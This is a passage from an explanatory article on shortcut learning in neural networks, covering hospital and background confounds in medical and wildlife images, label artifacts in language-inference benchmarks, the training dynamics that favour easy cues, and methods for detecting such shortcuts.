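| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

With whole pictures, the error rate more than doubled at the new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so Beery and colleagues think it probably doesn't explain the difference.

It is less certain how much of the gap is due to the background. Cropping to the animal removes most of the scenery, and it cut the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, as we would expect if the scenery had been misleading the network. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the image, and it helped at the familiar locations too. The relative increase in errors at unfamiliar locations grew slightly, from 115% to 140%, so something besides the scenery must have changed. The cropped pictures still differ in lighting, camera type and camera angle, and the network may have depended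 on any of these. Researchers still use the data to study recognition in unfamiliar regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

### Networks that recognised the hospital

In medical images, the hospital is the equivalent of the camera location. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

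A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. The combined score can be higher than both because it also compares sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other. More than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy X-rays came from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is nearly enough to rank the sick patient above the healthy one in those comparisons. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

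Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify its source.

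The same problem can occur within a single hospital. Another network classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

These results show that the networks could have used the hospital as a cue, but not that the pneumonia network did. To test whether it did, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports the AUC for each training set.

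| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the network did equally well there and in Indiana. The more their pneumonia rates differed, the better it did at the training hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. The experiment is strong evidence of a shortcut because the researchers controlled the spurious correlation between hospital and pneumonia, and the network's advantage at the training hospitals grew with that correlation and disappeared without it.

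It is weaker evidence about how much the shortcut harms patients elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its AUCs are imprecise. In the original, unadjusted data, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained on one hospital each. It had more data to learn from, and its reliance on which hospital an image came from seems to have inflated its score at the training hospitals more than it reduced its performance elsewhere. Its AUC of 0.931 at the training hospitals still overstated how well it would perform in Indiana.

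### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020 many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking the positive and negative examples from entirely different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this close to the worst possible case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. With such data, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

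They reproduced the usual approach, with positive images gathered from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second dataset that looked more uniform, since all its images came from the region of Valencia in Spain. Its negatives came from one hospital and its positives from several, at different times. The copy of the preprint that includes its figures gives the results, which DeGrave and colleagues averaged over repeated training runs:

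| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network trained in the usual way lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Choosing images from a single region did not help.

The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because published images may show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish positive cases were identified by laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. Simpler networks had the same problem. Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that changing the network's design had a limited effect, while changing the data had a very large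 one.

Maps of influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' influence by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. With the marker from the positive image, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about even. Only about four in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The network's estimate for the positive X-ray fell with the other marker, but it still classified the image as positive, so it must have been using other evidence too.

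Patient position was another cue. The shoulders tended to appear higher in COVID-positive images, and moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the network's COVID-19 score. This difference existed in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well on the supposedly independent test. Sex could work the same way if COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, because other networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that good results at an outside hospital do not prove that a network is relying on signs of the disease.

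Whether a dataset contains shortcuts may depend on who assembles it. According to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That study looked for those particular cues, so the three collections may contain others, such as markers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use.

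### Sentences that give away their labels

Language benchmarks had similar problems, and natural language inference is one of the best-studied cases. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. *HypoNLI* (2020) points out that a proper decision should depend on both sentences.

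Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) by reading a premise and inventing sentences to fit the labels. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on a loading dock. The neutral hypothesis is that she is selling the sticks to support her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for them.

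In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues argue that this way of working leaves traces in the hypotheses. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is often to put "not" in it, and an easy way to write something neutral is to add a purpose that the premise doesn't mention. To test how much such traces could help a system, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each one.

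If the data were well balanced, a reader who could not see the premise would do little better than guess among the three labels. The classifier did well enough without the premise that Gururangan and colleagues concluded a system can perform well on these datasets without modelling inference at all.

SNLI still contains words that hint at the label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the hypotheses. The model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradictions, 0.62 for neutral sentences and 0.58 for entailments, so contradictions seem to be the easiest to spot.

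*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers still succeed without the premise when language models, rather than crowd workers, write the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses written by language models share some patterns that differ from the crowd workers'.

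If a system succeeds without the premise, the dataset must contain a usable shortcut, but a system given the complete input doesn't necessarily use it. The same caveat applies to the results on skin images from which researchers had erased the lesion.

### When the words match but the meaning doesn't

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested systems that received both the premise and the hypothesis. They suspected that these systems used rules of thumb about how the two sentences overlap. The simplest rule is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. They built HANS, a test set with many examples in which such rules give the wrong answer.

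The hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from the premise "The lawyer was thanked by the judge", and the overlap rule correctly gives "entailment". The hypothesis "The lawyer thanked the judge" contains the same words but doesn't follow, since the judge may not have been thanked in return. The overlap rule wrongly gives "entailment" again. A system has to use word order and grammar to tell the two hypotheses apart.

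Two other rules are special cases of this one. A model following the subsequence rule treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed, so it would infer "the lawyer slept" from "The judge near the lawyer slept." A model following the constituent rule treats any complete grammatical unit in the premise as entailed, so it would infer "the judge resigned" from "If the judge resigned, the lawyer celebrated."

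Such rules work on the kinds of examples common in ordinary datasets, so models that use them score well on test data from the same distribution. McCoy and colleagues tested systems trained on MNLI, a dataset for the same task. One was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and one of the best systems available. All of them did very poorly on HANS.

HANS sentences could also be difficult because their structure is unfamiliar. The kind of mistake helps to distinguish this explanation from reliance on word overlap. A confused system should make errors in both directions, whereas one that used overlap should wrongly answer "entailment" but seldom miss a real entailment. McCoy and colleagues consider the failures a sign that the systems had adopted the rules, although a system might also use overlap only when it can't work out the grammar.

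### Balancing the cue words

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that BERT's best run scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension, three points below the average for people without training. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. The system has to choose the warrant that makes the argument work, so guessing would give 50%.

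This surprised them, and they found that certain words in the warrants were linked to the right answer. The task's structure makes it possible to cancel such links. Suppose the claim is that a museum should be free, and the reason is that its tickets bring in little money. The right warrant is "the museum does not need that money" and the wrong one is "the museum needs that money." If we reverse the claim, so that the museum should not be free, the right and wrong warrants swap.

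Niven and Kao built a balanced dataset containing both versions of every question, so each warrant is right once and wrong once. A system can then no longer benefit from "not", or any other word in a warrant, without relating the warrant to the claim. BERT and all the other models they tested performed at chance on this dataset. Niven and Kao concluded that the cues accounted for all of BERT's 77%.

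The task's designers had come close to finding this. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that when they added the reversed version of each question to the training data, their neural models did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that word occurrence alone was not enough to solve the task. But we would also expect this result if the models had been learning from those words, because the reversed questions cancel the cues.

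## Why training prefers the easy cue

Data collection explains why so many benchmarks contain surface cues, but not why networks rely on them when a better rule often fits the same data. ResNet-50, for example, learned to classify by shape once the textures in its training pictures were no longer reliable. Networks rely on surface cues largely because of how gradient descent adjusts the weights, as a model with just two weights can show.

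### The first step

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get an output f. The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of f is the model's answer. Suppose the model receives two inputs, a core feature and a cue. The core feature equals y, so it is always right and has a size of 1. The cue equals 5y in 95% of the examples and −5y in the other 5%, which are the exceptions. The core feature could be a faint structure in a lesion, and the cue could be a large, high-contrast object beside the lesion.

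The cross-entropy loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−yf)), and each step of gradient descent changes the weight on input j by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[\,q\,y\,x_j\,], \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

Here q is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong label. Examples the model gets confidently right have a q near zero and hardly affect the weights.

Training starts with both weights at zero, so q is 0.5 for every example. The average for the core feature is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For the cue it is 0.5 × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25, because the exceptions push the weight in the opposite direction. After one step the weights are 0.5η and 2.25η. An input's contribution to the output is its weight times its size, which gives 0.5η for the core feature and 11.25η for the cue. The cue therefore has 22.5 times as much influence as the core feature, even though it is less reliable.

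The cue's size affects its contribution twice, once through the gradient and once through the output. With the cue rescaled to a size of 1, its contribution after the first step would be 0.45η, and the core feature would contribute more than the cue from the start.

### A cue that is never wrong

If the cue has no exceptions, the two averages at the first step are 0.5 and 2.5. All the examples then have the same yf, and so the same q, at every later step too. The weights keep growing but stay in the ratio 1 to 5.

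Weights proportional to (1, 5) are also the maximum-margin solution. The margin is the smallest value of yf over the training examples, for weights whose squares add up to 1. A larger margin means the inputs have to change more before the model makes a mistake. These weights give a margin of 26/√26, or about 5.1, and the cue supplies 25/26 of it. A model that uses only the core feature has a margin of 1.

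If the cue later reverses, yf becomes proportional to 1 − 25 = −24, and the model gets every example wrong. The core feature still matches the label, but the cue's larger contribution outweighs it. The training data could not have corrected this, because both inputs fitted every label.

### A cue with exceptions

When the cue points to the wrong label in some training examples, the maximum-margin solution gives it no weight. A positive weight would lower yf for those examples, and a negative weight would lower it for the rest. The margin depends on the example with the lowest yf, so the best weights are (1, 0).

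Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, cite a proof that gradient descent on logistic regression with no penalty on the weights converges to the maximum-margin direction if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. It converges only as the number of steps goes to infinity. The table tracks the two-weight model during training with a step size of 0.1, using all the data at each step.

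| Steps | Core feature's contribution | Cue's contribution | Accuracy, cue right 95% of the time | Accuracy, cue right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

The core feature overtakes the cue after about 240 steps. Until then, the model's answers match the cue exactly, and its accuracy stays at 95%. An engineer who stopped training because accuracy had plateaued would keep the shortcut. After a million steps, the cue still supplies about 12% of the output on an ordinary example.

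The core feature takes longer to overtake the cue when exceptions are rarer. In this model, it needs more than 20,000 steps if one example in 1,000 is an exception. In a real network, it may never overtake the cue, because real core features are seldom perfect and the network has other ways to fit the exceptions.

### Gradient starvation

The core feature catches up slowly because learning the cue removes most of the gradient. After ten steps, q is down to about 0.06 on the ordinary examples. The average that sets how fast the core feature's weight grows has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.1, and almost half of that comes from the exceptions. Without exceptions, the average would shrink towards zero.

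*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It analyzed a class in which all examples share one feature and only some have a second. The common feature slows the network's learning of the rarer one.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved a more general version for two features whose learning is linked. The stronger one feature is, the less the fully trained network responds to the other. The proof covers only networks in the linear regime, an approximation for extremely wide networks in which the output depends linearly on small changes to the parameters. The group tested ordinary deep networks by experiment.

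In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could pass between them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard changes to the optimiser and the network restored the curved boundary.

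In another experiment, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80 to 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. With ordinary training, the network reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits.

This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because colour was the better predictor in training as well as the easier one. The dataset's designers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the shape of the digit agreed with the label only 75% of the time. Even an ideal classifier for the training data would have followed colour whenever colour and shape disagreed.

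Pezeshki and colleagues trained a second network with a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature, so the other features keep receiving some gradient. This network scored 68.4% on the test. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour cue. The second network had also learned enough about shape to classify most of the test digits correctly despite the reversed colours. However, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, which an engineer facing an unknown shift could not do.

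They illustrate the point with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A student can solve every exercise by following the arrows. Noticing them does no harm in itself, but it removes the need to learn chess.

### Fast and slow patterns

The two-weight model also shows why some patterns are learned faster than others, and the calculation is simplest with squared error in place of cross-entropy. Training then splits into independent directions, each with its own speed. The speeds are the eigenvalues of the matrix that holds the average products of the inputs:

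$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are about 25.8 and 0.18, so the model learns one direction about 140 times as fast as the other. The fast direction, roughly (0.18, 0.98), consists almost entirely of the cue. When the model has learned the fast direction but little of the slow one, the cue contributes about 0.88 to the output and the core feature about 0.03.

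For very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel takes the place of this matrix. It measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns over the inputs, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues sooner. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the surface cue. They proved for linear networks that patterns for larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the clusters are otherwise comparable. A network can therefore learn a cue quickly because it is common as well as because it is large.

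Their second result concerns the end of training. With squared error, the larger clusters keep more influence on the output even after the network has converged, provided that the examples within each cluster vary. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the final weight on cluster k is, apart from its sign,

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

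where π is a cluster's share of the data, μ its centre and σ² its variance. With no variance, π cancels out and the size of the cluster no longer matters. With variance, the weight rises with the cluster's share of the data.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the tendency towards a large margin can't be the only cause of shortcuts. As the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error gives, and squared error still favours the larger clusters.

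For deep networks they have only measurements. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 and two datasets common in this research. Waterbirds shows birds on backgrounds of land or water, and 95% of the training backgrounds match the type of bird. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which in this dataset mostly belongs to women. In both, the shortcut labels aligned better with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so some agreement between the two was to be expected. A cleaner test used digits with a patch in the corner. Enlarging the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels increased the alignment, as the theory predicts.

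### Simplicity bias

Besides size and frequency, the shape of the boundary a network has to draw affects how easy a cue is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), a simple feature needs one cut, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. A complex feature arranges positive and negative examples in alternating bands, or slabs, and separating five slabs takes four cuts.

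The researchers built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. After training, shuffling the simple feature among the examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features did not change their predictions. This held even with 249 complex features. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them when the simple feature was missing.

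Four standard image networks trained on images that each had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. The networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

In these tests, the networks could ignore the complex features without doing any worse on the training distribution. In another test, much closer to the two-weight example, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven slabs, was always right. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced this to about 50%. The researchers had searched over four training settings, including step size and batch size, but found no combination that made the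 networks use the complex features.

The networks reached at least 98.4% training accuracy, which the simple feature alone could not provide, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions by memorising accidental details in them. Memorised exceptions no longer produce the gradient that would make the network learn the better feature. This is one reason a nonlinear network may never reach the solution that the two-weight model eventually finds.

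Shah and colleagues also prove that in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a perfect simple feature and a perfect three-slab feature, the weights on the slab feature hardly move from their random starting values. The proof assumes a particular loss, a particular starting point and a bounded number of steps, and it does not cover the version with a 95% feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that such demonstrations depend on partly artificial datasets, where it is easy to say what counts as a feature. They give a general definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the evidence is still experimental.

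Many researchers credit the same bias with keeping large networks from overfitting, because a simple rule that fits the training data usually fits held-out data from the same source too. A surface cue can itself improve accuracy on that held-out data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off, for a regression model, between reliance on a spurious correlation and error on data from the training distribution. This is consistent with the ruler example, where using the ruler was the best policy within the original collection.

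### How predictive and how available a feature is

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the two-weight example, the core feature is more predictive and the cue is more available.

One experiment used artificial data with two features and controlled how well each predicted the label and how large it was. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was no more predictive, but its size was multiplied by a chosen factor. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. The experiment therefore measured shortcut bias, which is a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it.

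When both features were 90% predictive, the networks favoured the larger one. If the size difference was large enough, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias grew as the researchers added layers. It was also greater in networks with the usual nonlinear units than in linear ones, which were close to ideal.

That last finding differs from the two-weight example, where size mattered a great deal to a linear model, probably because the classes in that experiment overlapped and no weights could get every example right. Logistic regression then has a single best set of finite weights. Making a feature ten times as large makes its best weight a tenth as large and leaves the final answers the same. In the two-weight example, size matters either early in training or when the cue is never wrong and the weights grow forever.

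Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical account using the neural tangent kernel. By their measure of sensitivity, linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. Networks with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, depend more on whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance from each class's average to the midpoint between the classes. The more predictive the feature, the larger μ is. By this formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time would outweigh one that is right 90% of the time if it were more than about 24% larger.

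The exact figure is not very reliable, because the derivation assumes a very wide network with one hidden layer, approximates its kernel, and assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary. Lim and colleagues call that last assumption risky for real data. In their analysis, variation within clusters lets the larger clusters dominate a trained linear network. The two papers therefore disagree about whether linear networks are free of shortcut bias, although they test somewhat different things. Lim and colleagues vary how many examples share a feature, while the other paper varies how large the feature is.

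The experiments on images don't depend on these assumptions. In one, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours gave evidence about the label. ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when the circle covered more of the picture than the square, even if the square was more predictive. This may help explain why backgrounds are common shortcuts, since they usually cover more pixels than the animal in front of them.

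On a version of Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how often the background matched it. As the background matched more often, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell sharply, much more than an ideal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on those birds. Because these changes made the background less available, the improvement is good evidence that availability affects what a network learns from realistic pictures.

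### Why larger networks can do worse on exceptions

Larger networks usually score higher on average and might have room for both the cue and the intended rule, but they also have more room to memorise. The two-weight model shows this effect if each training example has its own extra input, which has a size of 10 in that example and is zero in every other. In a real picture, this input could be the particular noise across thousands of pixels.

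With 100 training examples, five of them exceptions, the maximum-margin solution no longer drops the cue. When the solution is scaled so that yf is 1 on every training example, the cue contributes 0.71 on the ordinary examples and the core feature 0.18. On the exceptions, the private inputs contribute about 1.53, enough to overcome the cue. The model gets all 100 examples right, but a new exception has no memorised input, so yf is 0.18 − 0.71 = −0.53 and the model gets it wrong. This happens even though the core feature was always right in training and training time was unlimited.

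Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real images. They grouped the examples by both label and surface cue, such as blond men, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures in the CelebA dataset, or 0.85%, show blond men. The researchers gave the rarer groups extra weight in the loss so that the networks could not reach a low loss by fitting only the common groups.

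| Dataset | Smaller model with the best result | Larger models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 73.4% | at most 57.6% |

Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. The larger models classified every blond man in the training set correctly but still did badly on new ones, apparently because they had memorised the individual pictures. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the rare groups, so choosing a small network does not make ordinary training safe.

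Training tends towards solutions that need little memorising. A model that uses the easy cue has to memorise only the examples the cue gets wrong, which may be far fewer than those an unreliable core feature gets wrong. Small models can't memorise these exceptions, so once the exceptions carry extra weight in the loss, relying on the cue makes the loss too high.

To check this, the team simulated 3,000 examples in which the cue was much less noisy than the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Large models again did worse on the exceptions. But they did best when the researchers replaced the cue with noise or made it agree with the label only half the time. Size alone therefore did not cause the harm, which also depended on the cue.

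The formal proof covers linear models with added noise inputs, which they can use to memorise examples. When at most one example in 2,001 is an exception to the cue and the cue is nearly noise-free, a model with enough noise inputs gets at least two thirds of some group wrong. A model without noise inputs, trained on unlimited data with extra weight on the exceptions, can keep its error below a quarter in every group. These conditions are far more extreme than those in CelebA or Waterbirds, and the results for deep networks are experimental.

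### Noise in the data and in the training steps

If memorised noise helps a shortcut persist, noisier data should increase reliance on it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that adding random noise to pictures of coloured digits increased reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Using fewer examples at each training step reduced that reliance.

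The paper explains both results with a game in which the training examples are the players. At each step, an example pushes the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the fall in its loss. Pushing towards the core feature can bring a higher payoff if most other examples do the same, but the shortcut is safer if they don't. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Under the paper's assumptions, every example ends up pushing towards the shortcut when the network trains on all the data at once, and towards the core feature when it trains on small random batches. Small batches have this effect because their make-up varies by chance, and the payoffs vary with it.

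The theorems assume that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. The researchers checked this in the last hidden layer of one small network, where three of the 32 units carried the digit and a different one carried the colour. A deep network trained on photographs may not separate the two features so clearly.

The reported accuracies are also weak evidence that small batches help. The network scored 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with all the data in one batch, but both figures come from test data with the same distribution as the training data, which is a poor way to detect a shortcut. Small batches are not enough in general, since Shah and colleagues used them too and their networks still relied entirely on the simple feature. According to the game-theory paper, it may be hard for a network to change course once it has learned a lot about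 the shortcut early in training.

### Where the shortcut sits in a network

In the two-weight model, the shortcut is a weight that is too large. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tried to find where shortcuts are located in deep networks. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each and simultaneously trained two copies that shared some blocks, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut. By changing which blocks learned from which data, they could measure how much each block added to the error on clean images.

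One shortcut was a digit blended strongly into the corner of each photograph that indicated its class. When almost every training picture had the right digit, ResNet-18's error on clean pictures rose from 4.3% to 25.3%. No single block accounted for the whole increase in any of the four networks. The corner digit mostly affected the early and middle blocks. In CelebA, where the cue was the person's sex, the fifth block contributed most.

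Retraining only the final layer on clean data, by contrast, removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error, depending on the network and the dataset. Much of the information about the core features must therefore have reached that layer, even though the network's answers had made little use of it. A network that ignores a feature in its output, as in the shuffling tests on simple and complex features, may still represent that feature internally. These networks had trained on ImageNet beforehand, so they probably had many useful features before training on data that contained the shortcut.

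## How shortcuts are detected

Training the same network design on the same data with a different random seed produces a different network that scores about the same. The seed is a number that determines the random starting values of the parameters and, usually, the order of the training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Those models may still behave differently when conditions change.

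One illustration is a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days people stay infectious. With made-up numbers, β = 0.3 and D = 5 give growth of 0.1 a day, and so do β = 0.2 and D = 10. Both pairs fit the early case counts, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the shorter illness and 15% with the longer one.

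The team trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The networks differed much less under other changes, such as brightening, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

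A test on language models came closer to identifying a specific shortcut. Researchers made 100 versions of a BERT model that rates how similar two sentences are, and all of them agreed about equally well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Some versions therefore relied on gender far more than others, but the usual score did not show this difference.

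D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified problems from cases like surgical ink, where the cue may carry information that the rest of the picture lacks. If it does, a network needs the cue to get the best score on the original data, and we would expect every seed to produce much the same fault. Because the seed can decide which rule a network learns in an underspecified problem, a test for shortcuts applies only to the trained network tested, and engineers have to repeat it after retraining.

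### Training on what should be useless

In a partial-input test, researchers remove the part of each example that the task depends on and train a new model on the rest. If the model scores above chance, the remaining data contain a usable cue. Models have scored above chance on skin images with the lesions erased and on sentence pairs without the premise.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, looked for shortcuts in breast X-rays from a medical centre in St. Louis and from Britain's National Health Service. Many of the images carry view markers, small labels that tell which breast is shown and from what angle. The team erased all the breast tissue and trained a model to predict cancer from the markers alone. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and this model reached 0.691 on the American exams and 0.542 on the British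 ones.

The useful signal was the absence of a marker. In the American training data, 2.6% of images without markers showed cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with them. This difference doesn't seem to explain the whole result. In the American test data, markers were missing from 43% of images with cancer and 24% of images without it, and a rule based only on missing markers would have an AUC of about 0.59 on single images. The model may have done better than this by combining each exam's images or by using the markers' appearance.

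As with the erased lesions, this success doesn't show that a model given the whole image would use the markers. A score at chance doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because some cues work only in combination with the part that the researchers removed. For example, testing a classifier without the premise can't detect reliance on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

### Adding or removing the cue

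Counterfactual edits, such as the Heidelberg group's digital scale bars, test the finished model instead of the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn the result into a number. They take inputs that lack the cue c and that the model f does not assign to class j, add the cue, and count how many the model now assigns to j:

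$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They treat a model as reliant on the cue if the score is above 0.85 and as not reliant on it if the score is below 0.1.

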